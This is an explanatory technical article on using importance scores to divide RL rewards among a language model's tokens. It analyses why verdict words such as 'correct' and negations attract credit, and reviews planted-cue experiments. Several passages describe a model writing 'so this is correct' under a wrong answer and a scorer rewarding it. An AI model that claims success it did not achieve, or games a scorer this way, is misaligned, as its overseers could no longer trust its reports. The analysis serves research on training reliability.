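# Why saliency-based credit assignment favours verdict words and surface cues

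## How importance scores are computed and turned into token rewards

Saliency-based credit assignment is a way of deciding which words in a language model's text should get the credit or blame for the score the text received. It uses importance scores, which come from research on explaining AI models and rate how much each word mattered to a model's output. Researchers first used these scores to check models, for example to find out whether a sentiment classifier depends on the text of a film review or only on the star rating inside it. More recently, several groups have used them in training, so that words with high scores receive more of the reward. However, high scores tend to fall on words that reveal the judgement ("correct", "8/10"), on negations and on formatting, while the facts and steps that made the response good or bad often get lower scores.

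Take a question from school arithmetic. A jacket costs 80 euros after a 20% discount; what was the original price? A language model might answer:

The sale price of 80 euros is 80% of the original price. Dividing 80 by 0.8, rather than adding 20% to 80, gives an original price of 100 euros, so this is correct.

A teacher would probably give nearly all the credit for this response to the decision to divide by 0.8. A pupil who instead adds 20% to 80 gets 96, which is wrong, and everything after that decision is routine. The "not" warns against a common mistake, but the answer would be just as right without it. The bold heading, the bullets and the phrase "so this is correct" contribute nothing to the answer. A model that had arrived at 96 could have written that phrase just as easily.

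The response's content is the facts, steps and choices that determine its quality. "Correct" is a verdict word, meaning that it states, or nearly states, the judgement someone is trying to predict. The "not", the bullets and the heading are surface cues, which are features of wording or layout that may accompany good responses without making them good. Models handle all of these as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the response above has sixty or seventy.

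### The scorer

An importance score explains the output of a particular model, called the scorer. The scorer can be a classifier, which sorts texts into categories, or a reward model, which is trained on preferences or correctness labels to give each response a number. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that reward models are typically trained on comparisons between outputs for the same question. Process reward models give a number to each step of a response instead of one to the whole.

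The scorer can also be a judge, a language model prompted to state whether a response meets a criterion. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a question, a response and one criterion, and the judge generates "True" or "False". If it generates "True", the response earns that criterion's points.

Importance scores are computed from a single number, $F$. For a classifier, $F$ is the score or probability of a class, and for a reward model it is the reward. For a judge, Zhang and colleagues use the log-probability of the verdict the judge gave.

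### Six kinds of score

A scorer represents token $i$ as an embedding $e_i$, a long list of numbers. The gradient $\nabla_{e_i}F$ gives the rate at which $F$ changes with each of those numbers. Most importance scores are variations on this gradient or on removing the token and measuring how $F$ changes.

| Score | Formula for token $i$ | What it measures | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $a_{ji}=\mathrm{softmax}_i\left(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)$ | How much the scorer draws on token $i$ when it updates its representation at position $j$ | No |
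| Gradient norm | $\lVert\nabla_{e_i}F\rVert$ | How sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's embedding | No |
| Gradient times input | $\nabla_{e_i}F\cdot e_i$ | A straight-line estimate of how far $F$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | $(e_i-e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{e_i}F\left(e'+\alpha(e-e')\right)d\alpha$ | The token's share of the change in $F$ between a baseline text $e'$ and the real text $e$ | Yes |
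| Occlusion | $F(y)-F(y_{i\to\varnothing})$ | How far $F$ falls when one deletes or replaces the token in the response $y$ | Yes |
| Shapley value | $\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{\lvert S\rvert!\,(n-\lvert S\rvert-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$ | The average change in $F$ when token $i$ joins the text, over every order in which the $n$ tokens could arrive | Yes |

A signed score shows whether a token raised or lowered the output, while an unsigned score gives only the size of the effect, so two tokens with opposite effects can get the same score.

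In the attention formula, $q_j$ and $k_i$ are vectors of length $d$ that the scorer computes for the two positions, and the softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. A large model has many of these weights across its layers, so anyone who wants one number per token has to pick some or combine them. A more serious concern is that an attention weight describes how information mixes between positions, which is not the same as an effect on $F$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts the main families of score into one notation, cites earlier findings that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction.

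Gradients are popular because one backward pass through the scorer gives every token's score. Their best-known weakness is that they can miss an input that changed the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient score is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. The paper proposes integrated gradients as the remedy, which add up the gradients along the path from a neutral baseline to the real input. The scores then sum exactly to $F(x)-F(x')$, the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline. This takes between 20 and 300 evaluations instead of one.

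Occlusion needs no gradients. An early example for text, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), erases a word or phrase and measures how much this harms the model's decision. It also identifies erasures that improve the decision. Erasing each token in turn takes one run of the scorer per token. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid these repeated runs in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* by using the estimate $\nabla_{e_i}F\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing)$, where $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of a padding token that almost never occurs inside a response. This estimate is gradient times input with the padding embedding, rather than zero, as the baseline.

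Occlusion removes a token from the complete text only. The Shapley value repeats the removal for every subset of the other tokens, with $v(S)$ standing for the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. It is the fairest of the six methods, but Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for computing it exactly at about 20 features. Sixty tokens would need more than a billion billion evaluations, so in practice people estimate it by sampling subsets.

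These methods disagree substantially. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for the same classifier and the same sentence from a film review, the token "eastwood" is the most important under a gradient norm, the least important under gradient times input, and middling under integrated gradients. Implementation details also matter. Bastings and colleagues list six versions of the plain gradient score alone, which differ in how they reduce the gradient vector to a number and in whether $F$ is a probability or the raw score behind it.

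Importance scores can disagree without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Measured from a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients assign each input half the credit. Measured from $(1,0)$, they assign all of it to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ changed. Both results are correct for their baseline. But if the two inputs are always equal in real data, the model has never been given $(1,0)$, and it is unclear what the "absence" of one input should mean. This problem is common in text. In the jacket response, for example, the number 100 appears twice, and deleting one leaves a text that hardly anyone would write.

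### One reward, many tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a scorer or answer checker rates them, and training makes the tokens that led to good ratings more likely. The rating usually comes only once, at the end of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit for that rating among the model's choices, gives a typical response length of about 500 tokens for easy maths and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that browse the web or edit code often produce more than 100,000. If one bad tool call on the third turn makes an agent fail, dozens of sound actions after it receive the same penalty.

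Much of this work starts from group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeekMath introduced. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, gives each a reward $r_i$, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

In *OR Else* (2026), a positive advantage means that a response scores above the group mean, and a negative advantage means that it scores below. Training reinforces the tokens in responses with positive advantages and suppresses the tokens in responses with negative ones. Suppose a model answers the jacket question four times. Two responses reach 100 and earn a reward of 1, and two reach 96 and earn 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. In the example above, "divide", "not", the bullets and "correct" all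 get +1.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this uniformity. When the only reward comes at the end, the training update for a token is the advantage times the direction that makes the token more likely, and the advantage does not depend on the token's position. GRPO can therefore assign different credit to different responses, but it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

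Uniform credit can work because a token that makes no difference to the reward appears in good and bad responses alike, so over enough samples the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. The drawback is noise, which grows with the length of the response. Zhang's survey calls uniform credit a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses.

Still, the appeal of something finer is obvious. The scorer has processed the whole response to arrive at its number, and for the price of one backward pass an importance score appears to show where the number came from. Turning the scores into token credit takes one line. With $s_i$ for the importance score of token $i$ and $R$ for the reward of the response or step:

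$$\text{credit}_i=w_i\,R,\qquad w_i=\frac{\lvert s_i\rvert}{\sum_j\lvert s_j\rvert}$$

Wu and colleagues use these weights within each reasoning step and add the weighted share to the step's own reward. Zhang and colleagues replace the absolute values with a softmax over signed scores. The weights are still positive and add up to one, but a token with a strongly negative score gets almost no weight, whereas the absolute value would have given it a large share. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) instead uses attention to pick out a set of "high-flow" tokens and scales up the encouragement or discouragement they receive in GRPO.

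With absolute values, whether a token gains or loses depends only on the reward. In a response with a positive reward, the most influential tokens gain the most, including any that lowered the score. In every variant, the weights are shares of a fixed total. If "so this is correct" accounts for half of the importance in the jacket response, it receives half of the credit assigned this way, and the rest is split between the decision to divide by 0.8 and the bullets.

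### What a high score on a verdict word could mean

The token "correct" could get the highest importance score in the jacket response for at least four reasons, and they require different fixes.

The scorer may really rely on the word. One test is to put the same closing phrase under a response that arrives at 96 and see whether the score goes up. Bastings and colleagues describe earlier work that found this kind of reliance in sentiment classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model. The classifiers learned to largely ignore the text of a film review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". In such cases, a high importance score on the rating is correct, and the classifier or its training data needs fixing.

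A word may also score highly because the method mismeasures its importance, even though the scorer hardly uses it. This error is hard to tell apart from real reliance. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of separated a faulty method from a faulty model, or from the side effects of feeding a model unnatural inputs, so they argued from axioms instead. The two are easier to tell apart when researchers plant a cue themselves, because they then have good grounds for saying what the scorer uses.

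The word "correct" may also summarise the content. The model wrote it after doing the division and might have written something else if it had detected an error, so the word carries some information about the working. If the scorer processes text from left to right, its representation of "correct" in the last line also contains information from much of the earlier text. A large attention weight on that position in a late layer may therefore be an indirect weight on the arithmetic, so it does not show that the scorer ignores the arithmetic.

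Finally, an importance score may accurately explain a response and still be a poor training signal. It is computed by varying one token in a finished response while the rest stays fixed. Training changes what the model writes next time, and a model can easily write "so this is correct" after 96. Zhang defines causal credit differently, as the difference in expected reward when the model continues from the token and when it continues from an alternative at the same point. If the reward is whether the final price is right, the choice to divide by 0.8 gets a lot of credit under this definition and the closing phrase gets none, regardless of their importance scores. The survey warns against combining predictive value and causal contribution into one unspecified quantity called "credit", and computing token weights from importance scores more or less does this.

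More than one of these four can hold at once. A judge may rely on the closing phrase, and that phrase may also be a bad thing to reward, in which case the harms add up. It therefore helps to sort the evidence by which of the four it bears on. An experiment with a planted cue can separate reliance from mismeasurement, but it cannot show whether the scores are fit for training. A training run tests that directly, but a model can improve under weighted rewards even if the weights fell on the wrong tokens.

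## Why the mathematics favours verdict words and negations

A scorer small enough to work out by hand already produces the pattern. Suppose a response contains up to three facts, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and may end with the verdict word "correct", $v$. A fact counts as 1 if it is there and right, and 0 if it is missing or wrong. The verdict word counts as 1 if it is there. The scorer adds these up with fixed weights and turns the total into a probability that the response is good:

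$$z = 4v + 0.5\,(c_1+c_2+c_3) - 3,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With everything present, $z$ is 2.5 and $p$ is 0.924. Deleting "correct" lowers $z$ to −1.5 and $p$ to 0.182, a loss of 0.742. Deleting one fact lowers $z$ to 2.0 and $p$ to 0.881, a loss of 0.043. If we divide a reward in proportion to these losses, "correct" gets about 85% and each fact gets about 5%.

Other methods give the same ranking. Here the baseline is a text with none of the four:

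| Score | "Correct" | Each fact | Share going to "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.742 | 0.043 | 85% |
| Shapley value | 0.732 | 0.048 | 84% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.638 | 0.080 | 73% |
| Gradient times input | 0.280 | 0.035 | 73% |

The scorer weights "correct" eight times as heavily as a fact, so the methods are working properly when all four scores reflect that. Deletion exaggerates the difference a little because the probability curve is already flattening out at 0.924. A small drop in $z$ barely lowers the probability there, while a big drop reaches the steep part of the curve.

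Suppose the model that wrote the response writes "correct" only when all three facts hold. If it had got one fact wrong, it would also have left out the verdict word, so $z$ would be −2 and $p$ would be 0.119. The loss is now 0.805. With the same scorer, the same fact matters nearly nineteen times as much as before, and more than the verdict word does.

The reversal comes from holding the rest of the text fixed and does not depend on the particular numbers. With the rest of the text fixed, the verdict word outranks a fact whenever it has the larger weight. If the verdict instead changes with the facts, removing a fact loses both its own weight and the verdict's, which is always more than the verdict's weight alone.

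### Which of the two numbers is right

Statisticians have argued about this for years using other examples. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) use bike rentals. The season affects the temperature, the temperature affects how many bikes people rent, and a model predicts rentals from the temperature alone. The ordinary Shapley value of the season is zero. Heskes and colleagues object that this value counts only direct effects and ignores root causes. In their version, the temperature responds when the season changes. The season then receives half of the effect that passes through the temperature if one averages over both orderings, or all of it if causes must come first.

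They also attribute an opposing view to Janzing and colleagues. On this view, if the aim is to explain the prediction algorithm, its inputs are just numbers, and one can set the season without changing the temperature. The season's attribution should then be zero, because the algorithm never uses it.

In the toy scorer, 0.805 is the right number for improving the writer, but token credit trains the writer on 0.043 per fact, which is the right number for auditing the scorer.

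The same shift shows up in real data. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) trains a classifier to predict denials of US mortgage applications and explains it with SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values. SHAP attributes 0.8 percentage points of denial risk directly to race. The paper's causal analysis finds a direct effect of 1.9 points and another 6.1 points that run through the applicant's credit score and debt-to-income ratio. SHAP includes those 6.1 points in the scores of the two financial variables, mixed with ordinary credit risk. In much the same way, a verdict word such as "correct" receives credit that belongs to the facts behind it.

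Credit assignment sometimes requires holding a variable fixed. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice has bad credit and the bank turns her down. It would still have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit, and SHAP splits the blame about evenly between gender and credit. The sensible answer, that the bank rejected her for her gender, appears only if one holds fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. Urbaniak and colleagues note that holding the wrong variables fixed can make a variable downstream of the real cause score higher than the cause itself.

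Passing the verdict's credit back to whatever led to it is also unsafe, because the credit can reach a mistake. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking depends on the boulder and survival depends on ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. A response can have the same structure if the model makes a mistake and then writes a careful correction that scores highly. Credit passed back along that chain would reach the mistake. This cannot happen in the toy scorer, because the verdict requires all three facts.

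### Why "not" outranks the word it negates

Negations get high scores for a different reason, which needs no verdict and no writer. Take a sentiment scorer that gives "good" +1, "not good" −1, "not" on its own 0 and an empty text 0. There are two orders in which the words of "not good" can arrive, and the Shapley value averages over them:

$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\,(-1-1)=-1,\qquad \phi_{\text{good}}=\tfrac12\,(1-0)+\tfrac12\,(-1-0)=0$$

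"Not" receives the whole score, and "good" receives zero. This looks odd, since "not" expresses no opinion without something to negate. "Good" receives zero because it raises the score when added first and lowers it by the same amount when added second.

Deletion gives different numbers but the same order. Deleting "not" moves the score from −1 to +1, a change of 2, while deleting "good" moves it from −1 to 0, a change of 1. The unsigned deletion score is therefore twice as large for "not" as for "good", the word that names the quality.

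This depends on how much "not" lowers the score. Suppose "not good" scores $m$ instead of −1. Deleting "not" then changes the score by $|m-1|$ and deleting "good" changes it by $|m|$, so "not" ranks higher whenever it removes more than half of the score of "good" ($m < 0.5$). Shapley values rank "not" higher only when $m$ is negative. If a scorer gives "not good" +0.3, for example, deletion ranks "not" first and Shapley ranks "good" first.

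Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split a model's output into the effect of each input alone and the joint effects of groups of inputs. In "not good", "good" alone contributes +1, "not" alone contributes 0, and the pair contributes a further −2. The Shapley value divides the −2 equally, which leaves "not" with −1 and "good" with 0. Deletion gives the full −2 to each word, so "not" gets −2 and "good" gets −1. These sum to −3, although the two words together only lower the score from 0 to −1. Deng and colleagues consider this a flaw in deletion, since a method should distribute each joint effect exactly once.

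Trained sentiment models show the pattern too. *Joint Shapley values* (2021) includes a review that reads "aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", in which "won't" scores $6\times10^{-5}$ and "disappointed" scores $-2\times10^{-5}$. Both scores are tiny because the method divides the prediction among a huge number of word combinations, but the score for "won't" is three times as large in magnitude.

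Whether that is a defect is debatable. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) argues that "not" deserves a large weight in the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", because a score for the word in isolation would be near zero and would miss its role. This seems right as an explanation of the prediction. But it does not follow that writing "not" is worth encouraging, because the word's score depended on the words around it.

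The Shapley version also has the problem of unnatural inputs, because it averages over fragments such as "It not heartwarming". Chen and colleagues' C-Shapley avoids most of these fragments by using only runs of consecutive words.

All of this assumes that the scorer handles negation correctly, which it may not. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open and closed language models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did to the question without "not". A scorer that ignores "not" would give "not good" +1, and every method here would then give "not" zero. A low score for "not" can therefore mean that the scorer failed to process the negation.

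### The straight line behind gradient times input

Deletion and Shapley values compare actual outputs. Gradient times input only estimates the difference, and the derivation shows what the estimate leaves out. Write $e$ for the embeddings of all the tokens and change each one by $\Delta_i$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope, then its curvature and so on, gives

$$F(e+\Delta)=F(e)+\sum_i\nabla_{e_i}F\cdot\Delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\Delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\Delta_j+\dots$$

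$H_{ij}$ describes how the slope for token $i$ changes when token $j$ changes. To remove the whole text, set every $\Delta_i$ to $-e_i$ and rearrange:

$$F(e)-F(0)=\sum_i\nabla_{e_i}F\cdot e_i-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}e_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,e_j+\dots$$

The method keeps only the first sum in the expansion, which is gradient times input, with one term per token. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method therefore has a hidden reference, an input of all zeros, whether or not its users chose one. Zhang and colleagues use the same expansion to justify their token rewards. They reason that if the terms add up to roughly the change in the judge's output, each term can serve as that token's contribution.

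The dropped terms with $i=j$ describe a token's own curvature, which matters when the output levels off. Those with $i\neq j$ describe interactions between tokens. For "not good", for example, the sentiment scorer is $F=g-2ng$, where $n$ stands for "not" and $g$ for "good". When both words are present, the slope is −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". These sum to −3, but the true change is −1. The difference is the dropped interaction term, which equals +2.

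Deng and colleagues classify gradient times input as a method that treats the model as linear, which leaves no interactions to divide among the words. This is true of the estimate as a whole, but each word's slope still depends on context. The slope for "good" is negative only because "not" is present. However, the method doesn't correct for counting one reversal twice.

Single-word scores become hard to interpret when a pattern involves more words. *SPEX* (2025) studies a language model's wrong answer to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no dilemma. The paper finds a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Together they evoke the famous version of the puzzle, and the paper suggests that the model may have overfitted to it. A list with one score per word can't show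 that these four words matter as a group.

In the toy scorer, with $F=\log p$ as in Zhang and colleagues, the gradient estimate captures about a seventh of the actual change. From the empty baseline to the full response, $\log p$ rises by 2.97, but the gradient terms sum to 0.42. The scorer has no interactions in $z$, so the shortfall comes entirely from the curvature of the function that maps $z$ to a log-probability.

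### When the scorer is certain, or the verdict appears twice

That shortfall is a mild case of saturation, the flattening that produced a zero gradient in Sundararajan and colleagues' example. Stronger saturation can give a low score to the word that dominates the toy scorer. If the weight on "correct" rises from 4 to 8, the probability for the full response becomes 0.998, and deleting "correct" lowers it by 0.816, more than before. The word's gradient-times-input score on the probability falls from 0.280 to 0.012, even though the scorer now relies on the word more.

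The flat curve matters less for token credit than it seems, at least if the weights are simple shares of the total. It shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so "correct" still gets 84%. A softmax, however, depends on the absolute size of the scores. In the original toy scorer with $F=\log p$, "correct" scores 0.30 and each fact 0.04. A softmax with temperature 1 turns these into 30% for "correct" and 23% for each fact, which is close to an equal split. At a temperature of 0.1, "correct" gets 83%. The choice of temperature can therefore decide whether the verdict word gets nearly all the credit or little more than an equal share. The section "When a text states its own answer" covers measurements of saturation in reasoning models.

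Repetition can also hide the verdict. Suppose the response opens with "Correct:" and closes with "so this is correct", and either one is enough for the scorer. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so both copies get zero credit. Deleting any one of the three facts still lowers the scorer's output by 0.043, so the facts now share all of the credit and the verdict's share drops from 85% to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, either of which is enough to push the output to its maximum. When both are on, switching one off has no effect, and the gradient is also zero.

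Shapley values handle this better, since they include the cases where the other copy is absent. In the toy scorer, each copy gets 0.361, and together they get 82% of the credit. Other methods can arbitrarily credit only one copy. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) puts two equally sufficient patches into an image and finds that Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that preserves the output, tends to select only one. Most of the other methods tested credit both patches. According to the paper, this may not count in their favour, because some of them also credit patches that don't contribute to the output.

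Attention gives a reason to expect some redundancy in language models in particular. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer without position information gives the same output for one copy of a word as for any number of copies in a row. Attention weights sum to one, so the model takes an average, and adding identical copies doesn't change that average. Real transformers have position information, but when Leemann and colleagues trained several on data where each "perfect" should add to the score, the outputs stayed almost constant as the word repeated.

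They propose to describe each word with two numbers instead of one. Its value is the word's effect on its own, and its importance is its weight in the average. Deleting one copy of a repeated verdict word then has a smaller effect than deleting a single copy, but not zero. Suppose each "correct" has value 1 and weight 9, and the rest of the text has value 0 and a combined weight of 1. One "correct" yields a score of 0.9, and two yield 18/19, or about 0.947. Deleting the only copy therefore lowers the score by 0.9, while deleting one of two lowers it by about 0.047.

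It is less clear how often complete redundancy occurs. Mueller, writing about components inside networks, noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown a case in a large language model where several active causes were each fully sufficient. More often their effects add up, so each one remains detectable. But researchers had found backup components that take over when another is switched off, so deleting a component could seem harmless even though it had been producing the effect.

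### Where a weight of 4 might come from

The toy scorer favours "correct" because its weight was set by hand to 4. Real scorers learn their weights from data, and there is an influential argument for why this gives single words too much weight.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) starts from the ideal that no single word should reveal the label in a task that tests language understanding. A text containing "amazing" could be praise, sarcasm or "not amazing at all", so half of such texts should be positive and half negative. The paper calls a task a competency problem if it meets this condition for every word.

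People do not collect data like that. Gardner and colleagues model the bias as rejection: whenever someone comes across a negative text with "amazing" in it, they discard it with probability $r$ and draw another. Out of 100 balanced texts with the word, all 50 positive ones survive and $50(1-r)$ of the negative ones do. The chance that a surviving text is positive is therefore

$$p(\text{positive}\mid\text{amazing})=\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

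With no bias, the probability that an example containing the word is positive is one half. It rises to two thirds if people discard half of the negative examples, and to one if they discard all of them, so that the word alone determines the label.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. Weak correlations therefore become easier to detect and learn. With $r=0.1$, the proportion is 0.526. This is about half a standard error above 0.5 in 100 texts, which is indistinguishable from chance, but more than five standard errors above it in 10,000 texts.

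Gardner and colleagues tested every word in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and found that many were detectably tied to a label. "Nobody" was an extreme case that appeared almost always in contradictions, but even "for" and "to" were more common in neutral pairs. They then fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. For the 50 words most tied to a class, the model's probability for that class was 8 to 15 percentage points higher than for the 50 words least tied to it. On RTE, a similar task with roughly a hundredth of the data, the gap was 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are highly unnatural, so the test measures a tendency that may not carry over to full sentences.

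Adding minimal pairs such as "good" and "not good" can remove the ties between words and labels, but only under certain conditions. If the edits are independent of which words they touch, they should in theory flip the label about half of the time. Edits to a set of yes/no questions came close, with a median of 43% per word, and nearly all of the ties disappeared. Edits to film reviews flipped the label every time, and the ties stayed about as strong as before.

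Verdict words can correlate with correctness even when the data collector is unbiased, because writers use "correct" mostly when the work looks right. The word also means roughly the same thing in every response, whatever the question, so thousands of examples all push its weight in the same direction. The 0.8 in the jacket problem is decisive there but wrong or irrelevant in most other problems, so averaged over a dataset it has almost no value for predicting whether a response is right. Verdict words are very far from Gardner and colleagues' ideal, in which words matter only in combination, whereas content comes close to it. A scorer that learns simple patterns first will therefore tend to learn the verdict words.

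Gardner and colleagues are deliberately strict in calling every such correlation spurious. They concede that "amazing" is a useful clue for someone who just wants to sort film reviews. "Correct" is also a useful clue, as long as writers keep using it honestly.

### Two scorers that agree on every natural response

These derivations establish a tendency. If a scorer puts more weight on the verdict than on any single fact, the verdict gets the most credit in a fixed text, except under saturation or repetition. If a scorer reverses its judgement at "not", then "not" gets more credit than the word it modifies. We cannot derive how often real scorers meet these conditions, and we may not be able to determine it even from a large sample of ordinary responses.

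Consider a second scorer that never looks at the verdict word and instead gives a bonus of 4 when all three facts hold:

$$z'=4\,c_1c_2c_3+0.5\,(c_1+c_2+c_3)-3$$

If the writer says "correct" exactly when all three facts hold, the two scorers give the same output for every response the writer produces. Their importance scores are still completely different. In the second scorer, deleting "correct" leaves the score unchanged, while deleting any one fact lowers it by 0.805. The scorers' outputs can differ only on a response the writer would not produce, such as the wrong jacket answer of 96 with "so this is correct" added under it.

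The other unknown is how often the writer ends a failed response with "correct". If it does so half the time, a wrong fact lowers the score by 0.424 on average instead of 0.805. The verdict word's own effect is 0.742, so it affects the score more than any single fact once the writer claims success in more than about 8% of its failed responses.

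## Experiments with planted cues whose importance is known

The two scorers at the end of the last section agree on every natural response, so researchers cannot tell from ordinary data whether a high score on "correct" is accurate. They therefore insert a cue that determines the label, train a classifier on the modified data and confirm that the classifier uses the cue. Then they check whether each importance method ranks the cue first. If a method ranks it low, the method is wrong, because the classifier had no other information to use.

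An older approach compares saliency scores with words that people have highlighted as evidence. Sarpong and Commey note that human highlights cannot establish what a model relies on, whereas a planted cue can. For example, a reader might highlight "dull" in a film review while the classifier relies on the star rating. A saliency method that scored "dull" highest would then match the reader's highlight but be wrong about the classifier.

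### Invented tokens in film reviews

Bastings and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2021. They used film reviews of about 20 tokens (SST2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They copied some of the examples, inserted the invented tokens #0 and #1 into the copies, and set the copies' labels to match the tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

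The cue took three forms. In the simplest, #0 meant label 0 and #1 meant label 1. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, both tokens appeared and the first one gave the label. The last two forms imitate ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" means little by itself. For these, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token alone did not indicate the label.

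The experiments used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. On test sets where only the cue predicted the label, every model trained with the cue got at least 99.7% right. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the same test sets, so nothing else in the text predicted the label. Training with the cue barely changed accuracy on unaltered text.

The table gives precision, the share of the cue's tokens that a method placed at the top of its ranking (the top one for a one-token cue, the top two for a two-token cue). Each figure is an average over the nine combinations of dataset and cue, with the lowest result in brackets. LIME repeatedly masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

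| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 (0.87) | 0.61 (0.37) |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.83 (0.59) | 0.85 (0.66) |
| Integrated gradients, masked or unknown word as baseline | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.84 (0.71) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29) | 0.82 (0.35) |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.42 (0.34) | 0.35 (0.20) |

For BERT, the simple gradient norm beat every other method, although earlier work had sometimes dismissed it because it has no sign. For the LSTM, it found single-token cues in film reviews, but when the cue was a pair of tokens it usually found only one. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

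Gradient times input, by contrast, found the single token every time in the LSTM but in only 29% of the short reviews in BERT. Success on this easy cue also did not carry over to harder ones. On long reviews, the method's precision in the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue needed a second token.

Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. With the ordered pair in short reviews, precision for BERT was 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens and 0.14 with padding tokens. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. With an all-zero baseline, the results for BERT were the same as for gradient times input, which takes less computation.

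Details such as how the gradient's components are combined can change an experiment's conclusion. Bastings and colleagues mention another group that averaged the components and found single-token cues in SST2 only 12–13% of the time. They attribute this low rate to the averaging, because positive and negative components can cancel.

The ranking is awkward for token credit because the method that found the cue most reliably in BERT is unsigned. Gradient times input, the signed method underlying the token rewards of both Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, ranked near the bottom. BERT is far smaller than a modern judge and works differently, so the numbers may not transfer to one. Each result also comes from a single training run.

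### "A" and "the" in beer reviews

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that some earlier planted-cue tests were flawed because a classifier can ignore a perfect cue if the original content predicts the label just as well. One such test used pictures of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds and counted only the background as a correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that data, and it could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone.

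To fix this, they scramble the labels before planting the cue, keeping each label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. Without the cue, no classifier can then have an expected accuracy above $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ the original content doesn't help predict the label, so any accuracy reliably above 50% must come from the cue.

For text, they took 12,000 beer reviews and labelled them positive or negative at random. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over eleven training runs, they received 10.3% of the attention on average, still not much more than their share of the text.

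In a second test, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the useful articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points. One model gave them almost all of its attention, while others gave them very little. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0%, and the useless articles in the first half received about 12.6%.

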